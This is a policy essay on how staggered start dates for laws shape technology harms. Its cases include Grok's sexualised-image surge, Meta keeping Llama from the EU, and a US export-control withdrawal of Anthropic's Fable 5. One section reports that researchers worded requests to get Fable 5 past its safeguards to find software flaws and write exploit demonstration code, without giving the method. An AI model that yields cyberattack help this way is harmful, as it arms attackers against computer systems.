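Britain's new offence became law on 19 June 2025 as section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act, but it could not take effect until a minister signed an order, and no minister did so for almost seven months. On 9 January, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt presses Ofcom on X's Grok* that the government was promising to act "in the coming weeks". Three days later, Kendall (2026) said in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* that the offence would come into force that week. Davies-Jones (2026) then told a parliamentary committee, in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, that she had signed the order on 15 January but that the offence would not start until 6 February.

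The gap between adoption and application lasted 232 days, and the surge in Grok images happened during it. In the written answer *Intimate Image Abuse*, justice minister Levitt (2026) gave the official reason for the delay, which was to let the criminal justice system prepare. Police and prosecutors need time to learn a new offence, but new offences normally start 21 days after a minister signs the order, so this one could have begun in July 2025. Ministers acted quickly once the scandal broke, which suggests that little preparation remained.

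The delay had a lasting effect because criminal offences don't apply to earlier conduct, so nobody can be prosecuted under section 138 for a request made in early January. The existing offence of sharing intimate images may have been hard to apply, because the user only asked for the picture and the Grok account posted it. The new offence covers the request itself, even if no image follows.

The offence would have done less to stop Grok. It applies to people who create or request images of adults, and sets no safety standards for image generators. It might have deterred some of the 19 million people in Britain who use X, but not users elsewhere who targeted British women. Making sexual images of children was already a crime.

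### Eleven months of investigation

Kendall told Parliament in January that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months". Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. It also planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. In its public case file, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom promised another update by the end of the year. It had not yet issued provisional findings, which must come before any fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

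The EU's case was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok, although it had been part of X since December 2024. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission could have challenged these omissions before anyone used the editing tool. It was already willing to penalise X, having fined it €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches of the DSA.

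Political pressure may have made the Commission more cautious. The US government has joined Musk's challenge to the €120M fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Ofcom defends its own pace by saying that X has a right to respond and that a decision has to survive an appeal. That justifies taking months over a fine, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the public unprotected in the meantime.

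### The EU bans the tools

The EU also responded with a new rule. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that make or alter realistic images, audio or video showing a recognisable person's intimate parts, or the person in a sexual act, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may sell other image generators in the EU only with adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection.

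The ban entered into force with the rest of the amendment on 27 July 2026 but applied only from 2 December, almost eleven months after the surge. On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission was asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms.

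Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing the ones that exist. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok on X, where the DSA already applied. The ban also covers Grok's app and small websites, which the DSA's rules for the largest platforms don't reach. But it refers to intimate parts and sexual activity, so many of January's bikini pictures may fall outside it.

### How much of the harm came from timing?

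xAI seems to have released the tool without adequate safeguards, and nothing suggests that it chose its launch date or markets to take advantage of a late law. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X cut the number of images sharply within about two weeks, before any of the late rules took effect.

Starting those rules earlier would have helped some victims. Under the American removal duty, a woman who found a nude image of herself could have demanded its removal within 48 hours. X needed such a deadline. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January. But Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, too many for individual complaints to keep up with. The duty also would not have covered most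 pictures of women in bikinis.

Later evidence also gives little reason to expect that having a law in force would by itself have stopped the abuse. Fontana and colleagues found new cases throughout a period that began almost two weeks after the British offence took effect, although they did not separate British users from others. They also cite a study that found a new American law had not reduced activity on three forums where people make such images.

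The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia show that authorities could act within days using existing powers. But a block also cuts off people who use Grok lawfully, and Ofcom has warned that blocking a site could seriously affect freedom of expression. The DSA lets the Commission act more narrowly by ordering interim measures when a suspected breach threatens serious harm to users. An order to switch off edits to photographs of real people would have left the rest of Grok running while the investigation continued.

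## Where frontier models are released first, and where they are held back

Meta took the law into account when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024 and 2025, whereas xAI did not choose Grok's markets this way. In June 2026 the US government, rather than a company, made the decision and had two models taken offline everywhere.

### Meta keeps Llama from European developers

In July 2024 Meta was preparing a multimodal version of Llama, its family of AI models, that could handle images as well as text. Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download and run the models themselves. It excluded the EU from this release, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). A month earlier, Apple had also cited regulatory concerns for withholding AI features from Europe.

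Meta's statement did not name a law. In its article *Meta*, the German news site heise online could not tell which law was responsible, and listed the AI Act and the EU's competition rules for large platforms among the candidates. According to Silicon Republic, Axios attributed the decision to Meta's uncertainty about how to train on Europeans' data lawfully under the GDPR. A month earlier the company had dropped a plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts after talks with the Irish regulator.

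The GDPR is the more likely reason Meta held back its multimodal models in the EU, since the AI Act's duties for such models were still a year away. But ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out that Meta planned to release them in the UK, which has similar data protection law. Meta was probably reacting more to how EU regulators might apply the law than to its wording. The GDPR had already applied for six years, so this was not a timing gap.

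Meta wrote the exclusion into its licence for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and kept it for Llama 4 in April 2025. The table is based on Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and the company's published answers to developers.

| Who | May build with the multimodal model? | May use a product that contains it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in the EU | No | Yes |
| EU resident employed by a company based elsewhere | Yes, for the employer's work | Yes |
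| EU resident acting privately | No | Yes |
| Company based outside the EU | Yes | Yes |

An American firm could therefore sell a product built on Llama to customers in Paris, while a European start-up could not build the same product. The clause protected Meta from legal risk, but it did not make Europeans safer, because they would still have been exposed to any dangerous fault in the model.

The Irish regulator's intervention over training data protected people. Meta kept European users' public posts out of its AI training for about eleven months. It started using them in May 2025, after making changes the regulator had recommended, including an easier way for users to object.

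### Was there a rush before 2 August 2025?

If developers had rushed to qualify for the AI Act's two-year grace period, we would expect launches to cluster in the last days before 2 August 2025. The table lists 15 of the best-known releases between June and September.

| Period | Releases |
|---|---|
| 1 June–18 July | OpenAI o3-pro (10 June), Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June, after months of previews), xAI Grok 4 (9 July), Moonshot AI Kimi K2 (11 July) |
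| 19 July–1 August | Alibaba Qwen3-Coder (22 July), Zhipu GLM-4.5 (28 July), Google Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) |
| 2–15 August | OpenAI gpt-oss and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 (both 5 August), OpenAI GPT-5 (7 August) |
| 16 August–30 September | DeepSeek-V3.1 (21 August), xAI Grok 4 Fast (19 September), Alibaba Qwen3-Max (24 September), Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (both 29 September) |

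Three releases fell in the last fortnight before the cut-off and three in the fortnight after it. The four months have 122 days, so if launch dates were random, a given fortnight would contain on average

15 × 14 / 122 ≈ 1.7 releases

and would contain three or more about a quarter of the time. Five would have had to fall in that last fortnight before chance became an unlikely explanation, at the usual 5% level. The test could therefore detect a stampede but not one or two firms hurrying. The result also depends on which releases count as major, and developers often time their launches to compete with each other, so the dates aren't really independent.

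The launches just after the cut-off are more informative than the count. OpenAI could have gained the two extra years for GPT-5 by releasing it six days earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 four days too late to qualify, although that model updated one released in May and may have kept the older model's grace period. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came out on the last qualifying day, but it was a slower, more thorough mode of a model already on sale, so Google had little to gain from the date.

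The break-even test helps explain the lack of urgency. Breaches in the first year carried no fines, developers soon replace their models, and most leading developers had already committed to much of the work by signing the Code of Practice. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms avoiding the AI Act, though they wrote in June 2025, before these duties began.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

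Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. 9to5Mac reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

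| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce applies export controls | No customers |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for some users | Over 100 US institutions |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Around 20 companies |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5, a day after the controls end | Users worldwide |
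| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 | The public |

The order restricted access by foreign customers, but Anthropic could not apply a nationality test, so the order led to a worldwide withdrawal. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5. Customers in every other country lost it too. American institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining partners in the US and abroad.

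The EU could not have ordered such a withdrawal itself on 12 June, because its AI Office's enforcement powers were still seven weeks away.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American firms send abroad. Its export bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

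The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order could reach Anthropic's foreign staff through this rule, since some of them work directly with the model's weights. Ordinary users receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this exchange counts as a release. The export bureau has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers to a huge number of questions. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code,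 and the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export.

The letter had other weaknesses. One provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in only certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban also covered a British hospital. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

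Rozenshtein sees an arguable basis for controlling particular answers, such as those that would help someone build cyberattack tools. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were failing. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision on X.

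### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

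Anthropic called the method narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model the company tried, even a much smaller one of its own, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this particular ability from attackers, who could have switched to another model right away, but it did take the model away from people who were using it to find and repair flaws.

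Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported. They don't rule out that someone who got past the safeguards once could have gone further. Before the product returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong, which makes a worldwide withdrawal harder to justify.

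Commerce could still defend acting quickly, because a government that waits for certainty about a model with these abilities may act too late. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, whereas Ofcom and the European Commission had investigated Grok for eleven months without a decision. But Commerce's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger, and the department reportedly planned no controls on other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was also in a court battle with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a security risk to defense suppliers after it sought limits on military uses of its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes critics who saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

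Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

The order also led politicians in Britain, France, Germany and Finland to call for AI that Washington could not switch off, and a German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. If they succeed, more frontier developers will work under governments whose rules differ and take effect at different times, and it will be harder for any one government to withdraw a model worldwide.

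### A voluntary framework and a "de facto" licence

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on the most capable models. As set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
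2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* places the 30 days before public release, but under the order they come before release to partners. The order sets no waiting period for public release. The 30-day period is a voluntary and much shorter version of the standstill for medicines, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

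Before the framework was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request to an American firm before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies, which *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes as American.

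OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the first companies.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but OpenAI had just seen the action against Anthropic. Conner accepts that this action may have been legitimate, but he worries that an administration could favour friendly firms without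 anyone outside knowing.

The argument fits June 2026 well. It is harder to tell whether the system has lasted, because officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. By October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no statute behind it. That is little protection if companies comply without going to court, as OpenAI did.

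A secret framework also creates a gap that nobody can plan for. A European regulator knows when duties under California's law begin, but not how long the US government will hold back the next model, or whether European companies will get it on the same day as American ones.

### Downloadable weights cross borders at once

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on computers under its control or its partners'. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass copies on, so publishing weights in one country makes the model available everywhere, whatever rules apply elsewhere.

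Meta's exclusion of the EU shows the limits of using a licence to restrict a downloadable model. Durner reports in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a blog post on Llama 3.2, that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU. A large European company would comply because it could be sued for breaking the licence, but a person in Lyon could ask a friend in Geneva for the files. The restriction therefore worked best on the firms least likely to misuse the model.

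Staggered start dates matter more for frontier models than for any other product in the earlier sections. When a country is late to regulate medicines, the delay mostly affects its own patients, but a developer in a country without a rule can publish model weights that reach every country the same day. Suppose country A requires safety tests from January and country B from the following January. If a developer in B publishes an untested model in June, people in A can download it as easily as people in B. A's regulator may be able to fine the developer if it offers the model there, but it can't remove the copies, so the most important rule is the one that applies in the developer's own country before publication.

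Even there, governments have limited tools. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but this exemption does not cover the most advanced models. American export regulations exclude software that is already widely available, so the order used against Fable 5 would probably not work on a published model. The Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points in the process.

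American constitutional law may narrow the options further. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. Whether weights count as speech is unsettled. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system protect free speech however the courts decide. American rules would not bind Chinese developers. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the reported flaw, belongs to a family of models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for download.

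## What the cases share and where frontier AI differs

A US order took Fable 5 offline worldwide within hours, but no government can recall a model whose weights are already public. The older cases from banking, privacy and medicine have no close parallel to either situation, but they still show what firms do when rules start at different times. The table lists them alongside two AI cases.

| Case | What moved | How long the window lasted | What the rule attached to | Who gained | Harm | What closed the gap |
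|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Basel III rules | Start dates, as governments waited for each other | 23 months so far between the EU and the US | Home country of the banking group | Banks given extra time | None measured | Still open |
| Swap trading | Euro trades between dealers, to European desks | 51 months | An American party to the trade | Large dealers | A split market, probably with less competition | A European duty, with recognition of platforms on the same day |
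| Facebook's terms | Contracts of 1.5 billion users, to California | 28 months for Brazil, over five years for India | Company's location, for users outside the EU | Facebook | Users lost access to the Irish regulator | National laws, one country at a time |
| Data transfers to the US | Nothing, as Meta kept sending data | Almost 3 years | Export of data from the EU | Meta and other exporters | Exposure to American surveillance | A new adequacy decision |
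| Medical devices | First launches, to Europe | Median of 1 or 36 months, by American approval route | Place of sale | Manufacturers and some patients | Almost three times the rate of alerts and recalls, cause uncertain | American approval, one device at a time |
| Dengvaxia | First launch, to countries with dengue | 3 years before EU approval | Place of sale | Most vaccinated children | Higher risk for about 125,000 children never infected before | New trial data and restricted licences |
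| Grok's image tool | Nothing | 232 days for the British offence | The user's conduct | Nobody clearly | About 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days | X's own limits, before the offence applied |
| Frontier model duties, EU before California | No sign of any move | 5 months | Place of sale | Nobody visibly | None measured | California's law |

Timing only partly explains the cases in the table. European device rules were weaker than American ones, and the duty on data transfers applied throughout but went unenforced. Researchers and journalists tend to write about gaps that somebody used, so the table probably overstates how often gaps are used.

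### When firms used a gap

When firms moved business or applications between jurisdictions, it cost them very little. Swap dealers already had desks in London and New York, Facebook only had to rewrite a contract, and device makers only had to choose where to apply first. There is no sign that any bank moved its headquarters, a far costlier step, to escape the Basel output floor.

How a firm used a gap depended mostly on what the rule applied to. For American banks and Facebook, the rules applied to the firm signing the contract, so they could avoid them by putting a different subsidiary's name on it. For drug and device makers, the rules applied to the sale. Moving would not have helped them, so they chose which country to enter first. The EU's legislators had the first kind of avoidance in mind when they wrote the AI Act. Its preamble, quoted by Yew and colleagues, gives preventing "circumvention"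 as a reason for covering foreign providers whose output people will use in the EU.

Late penalties mattered only in the Meta case, where the company sent data for 34 months before Ireland fined it. Swap dealers and Facebook broke no rule, so they faced no penalty, which has the same effect in the break-even test as a fine that never comes.

A firm also needs a window long enough to sell something in. Swap dealers make deals every day, so almost any window is long enough, but the maker of a new heart implant may launch one product in several years. AI models are closer to swaps. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in eleven months, so the year between California's law and New York's leaves room for several releases. Such frequent releases also make an exemption for old products less valuable.

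Grok fits this pattern least well. It caused obvious harm, but xAI moved nothing and seems not to have considered when the laws would take effect. People can therefore go unprotected during a gap that nobody set out to use, and a test based on a firm's profit will miss such cases.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

The race-to-the-bottom theory of regulatory competition predicts that governments will loosen their rules to attract or keep business. The American law professor William Cary made the idea famous in 1974, when he accused Delaware of weakening its company law to attract incorporations. But firms don't always respond as the theory predicts. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, notes in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that businesses have not fled in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules or low corporate taxes.

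In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described an opposite pull, the California effect. California has a large car market and strict emission limits. Carmakers must meet those limits to sell there, and building one kind of car for everyone is often cheaper than building two. Other states then tightened their standards to match California's.

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) extends the idea to the EU. Bradford argues that one government can set rules for the whole world, without any treaty, when five conditions hold:

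- Its market is too large for most foreign firms to abandon.
- Its regulators have the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish firms that break them.
- Its politicians and voters want strict rules.
- The rules cover something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital.
- Firms find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to keep several.

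Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when firms follow an EU rule worldwide. It becomes a de jure effect when other governments adopt the rule too, often because their exporters want domestic rivals to bear the same costs. The effect depends on how much firms sell in Europe. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed the practices of Korean and Japanese carmakers but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost no cars there.

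Finance comes closest to a race to the bottom, consistent with Bradford's point that capital is mobile. Britain and the EU postponed Basel rules while they waited for the United States, though they mostly delayed the rules rather than abandoning them. Even here, the harm is unclear. *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk* (Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada, 2023) found that larger bank flows into a country were associated with lower systemic risk there, especially when the money came from countries with stronger oversight, and interpreted this as mostly benign arbitrage. This is evidence against the most alarming version of the race-to-the-bottom theory, but the study concerns lasting differences in strictness rather than temporary gaps, and money may flow to banking systems that are already getting safer.

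Dealers could avoid trading with Americans in euro swaps but not in dollar swaps, which shows how much a market's pull depends on its size.

The case of personal data only partly supports the Brussels effect. Brazil passed a law much like the GDPR, but Facebook moved 1.5 billion users out of the GDPR's reach. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites behaved when visited from different countries. The sites made about half as many connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain as from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, and many others showed them mainly in the EU. The study calls this a "Brussels shield", because the law protects Europeans without doing much for anyone else. A website can detect a visitor's location and immediately change what it does, so its owner has little need for a single worldwide standard.

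### What has happened with AI so far

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's conditions to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. It predicted a partial Brussels effect, particularly for high-risk products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. A developer selling a separate European version might have to split the product early in its design and maintain both versions, so selling the European one everywhere could be cheaper. Nobody can test this forecast properly yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

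Early evidence conflicts on whether the AI Act is influencing companies outside the EU. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI developers around the world still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French company, cited the AI Act. Companies wouldn't normally discuss safety duties in a privacy policy, though, and those duties were only months old. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are based outside the EU. But a company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act anyway, and citing it doesn't show that the company changed anything for customers elsewhere.

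Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments keep control of what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where that brings economic gains. They cite Meta and Apple, which delayed or avoided launches in Europe. Such decisions are a problem for Bradford's theory, which assumes that firms can rarely afford to give up the EU market. Meta showed that a firm can stay in the market and withhold a single product.

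California exerts the clearest pull towards a common standard. IAPP's *The new frontier*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, describes New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act to match SB 53 as a rapid "Sacramento Effect". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, finds the same core priorities in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and expects a possible federal bill to borrow from them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that the match spares developers much of the extra burden that opponents of state laws had predicted. New York's legislators lowered their own penalties to match SB 53, but the state still gained its first frontier AI law.

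### Delay as a race between governments

While the EU was still debating whether to postpone its high-risk rules, Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, warned that a delay would damage the EU's credibility and let other jurisdictions move ahead with different approaches. The Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late. They were, but the Commission was also under trade and lobbying pressure. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, published by the Polish institute PISM, cites an estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier. Nobody outside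 the negotiations can say how much each factor contributed.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes such delays as a race between states. Each government fears that a rival will reach the most powerful AI first, so it puts off safety rules until it has a secure lead. If every government reasons this way, they all face the risks without any of them gaining that lead.

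The plan makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than fast, lightly supervised release removes. Abiri's strongest evidence is against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Votes on chat answers are a narrow measure and these figures are old, but Kimi K2.7's results in Anthropic's 2026 tests also suggest that a lead may not last.

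The American think tank ITIF argues the reverse in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026). It says foreign digital rules aimed at the same few US firms split the Western market, while Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. The claim about China goes too far, since China requires security assessments. But Beijing has also loosened its rules for the sake of speed, dropping the draft's general licensing requirement from its final 2023 measures.

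A more serious objection to Abiri is that a lead of a few months could grow if the leading developer uses its model to build the next one faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises economists' models of how such a prize affects caution. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Slowing down together is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their models can do.

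Governments have the same difficulty as the firms in these models. Basel members cited each other's delays even with a public dashboard, and a government that can't see a rival's best AI models has even less reason to trust that rival's promises.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The nearest precedent for harm that crosses borders is in finance. After AIG's bailout, the CFTC could apply its trading rule to American firms abroad because every swap has two identifiable parties. To apply a rule to published model weights in the same way, a regulator would have to know who had downloaded them and who had received copies since.

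Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. Abiri notes that Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and that other developers soon built many models from it. A drug's formula can leak too, but anyone copying the drug still needs a factory, and customs can stop the pills at the border. So when a model's weights become public in a country whose rules have not yet taken effect, countries that regulated earlier face the risks too.

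A law whose duties begin at sale also doesn't cover a frontier developer's own use of unreleased models, and California's duties cover that use only partly. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

Delay also does more harm when the product changes quickly. The Basel Committee agreed on its output floor in 2017, and the loans the floor will cover in 2030 will look much like those of 2017. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine the developer of a general-purpose model in August 2026, more than five years later. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung could say only that legislators might add duties for such models, which the proposal did not class as high-risk. A country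 that waits to see how well its neighbour's law works may end up copying rules for a kind of model that developers no longer make.

In one respect, AI may suit early regulators better than the older industries did. Bradford points out that a firm that can't split its product by country may have to meet the strictest rule on each point, even when those rules come from different countries. An AI developer in that position would apply both the EU's lower computing threshold and California's checks on internal use to the same model. This works only for duties that change the model or how the company handles it, because developers can write a separate report for each regulator, much as websites show cookie banners only to Europeans.

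### When learning needs a gap

The best argument for staggered rules is that countries can learn from one another. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic statement of this argument in 1932, when the Court struck down an Oklahoma law on the ice trade. The law seemed to favour monopoly, which Brandeis had opposed for decades, but he defended it (Supreme Court Historical Society, 2014). He wrote in his dissent that a state could act as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of experimentalism make a similar case for regulators today, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* contrasts their view with the EU's ambition to set a global standard for AI.

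Brandeis's condition was that a state's experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country. A law about ice meets it, and a law about a medicine mostly does, but the condition fails when a company in a state that has not yet acted can publish model weights that people everywhere can download.

Much of what states learn from each other's laws also doesn't depend on a gap in timing. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act less than three months after California's law took effect, too soon to learn much from how that law worked in practice. New York's legislators learned from its text, which they could have done even if both laws had taken effect on the same day. Comparing results requires different rules, but they can be in force at the same time. If one state gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and another gives them 15 days, officials can see which deadline produces better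 reports without leaving a third state's residents uncovered.

A gap in timing helps most when a rule might do serious damage and its effects take time to appear. Compulsory approval before release is the most likely example in AI, because a slow or badly designed process could keep useful tools from hospitals and people who defend computer networks. Other countries would have good reason to watch one country try it first. They have much less reason to wait before requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, since a poor first draft of those duties does little harm and legislators can amend it.

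A technology becomes harder to regulate once society depends on it, so waiting also carries risks. Ahern (2025) invokes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. The paper studies regulatory sandboxes, which let regulators learn about a product before it reaches the market. In a sandbox, a company tests a new system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, and both find out how the law applies to it. The AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, so 27 countries can experiment under one law. Researchers have little evidence yet on how well sandboxes work. Ahern also warns that if national authorities run them differently, companies may shop around for the most convenient one, which would recreate the same problem on a smaller scale inside the EU.

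## Coordinating start dates for frontier AI rules

Governments can narrow a timing gap by agreeing on a common start date or by making each country's start depend on adoption elsewhere. They can also leave the dates apart and use look-back clauses, standstills and backstops to make the gap less useful to firms.

### Common dates and triggers

A common start date is easiest when one body can impose it. The GDPR began to apply across the EU on the same day because EU law set the date. Separate governments have to rely on each other's promises. The European Commission and the American swap regulator kept their promises in January 2018, but most members of the Basel Committee missed their shared date.

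If governments set a common start date, countries that are ready have to wait for those that aren't. Governments can avoid this by agreeing on a deadline instead and letting any country start sooner.

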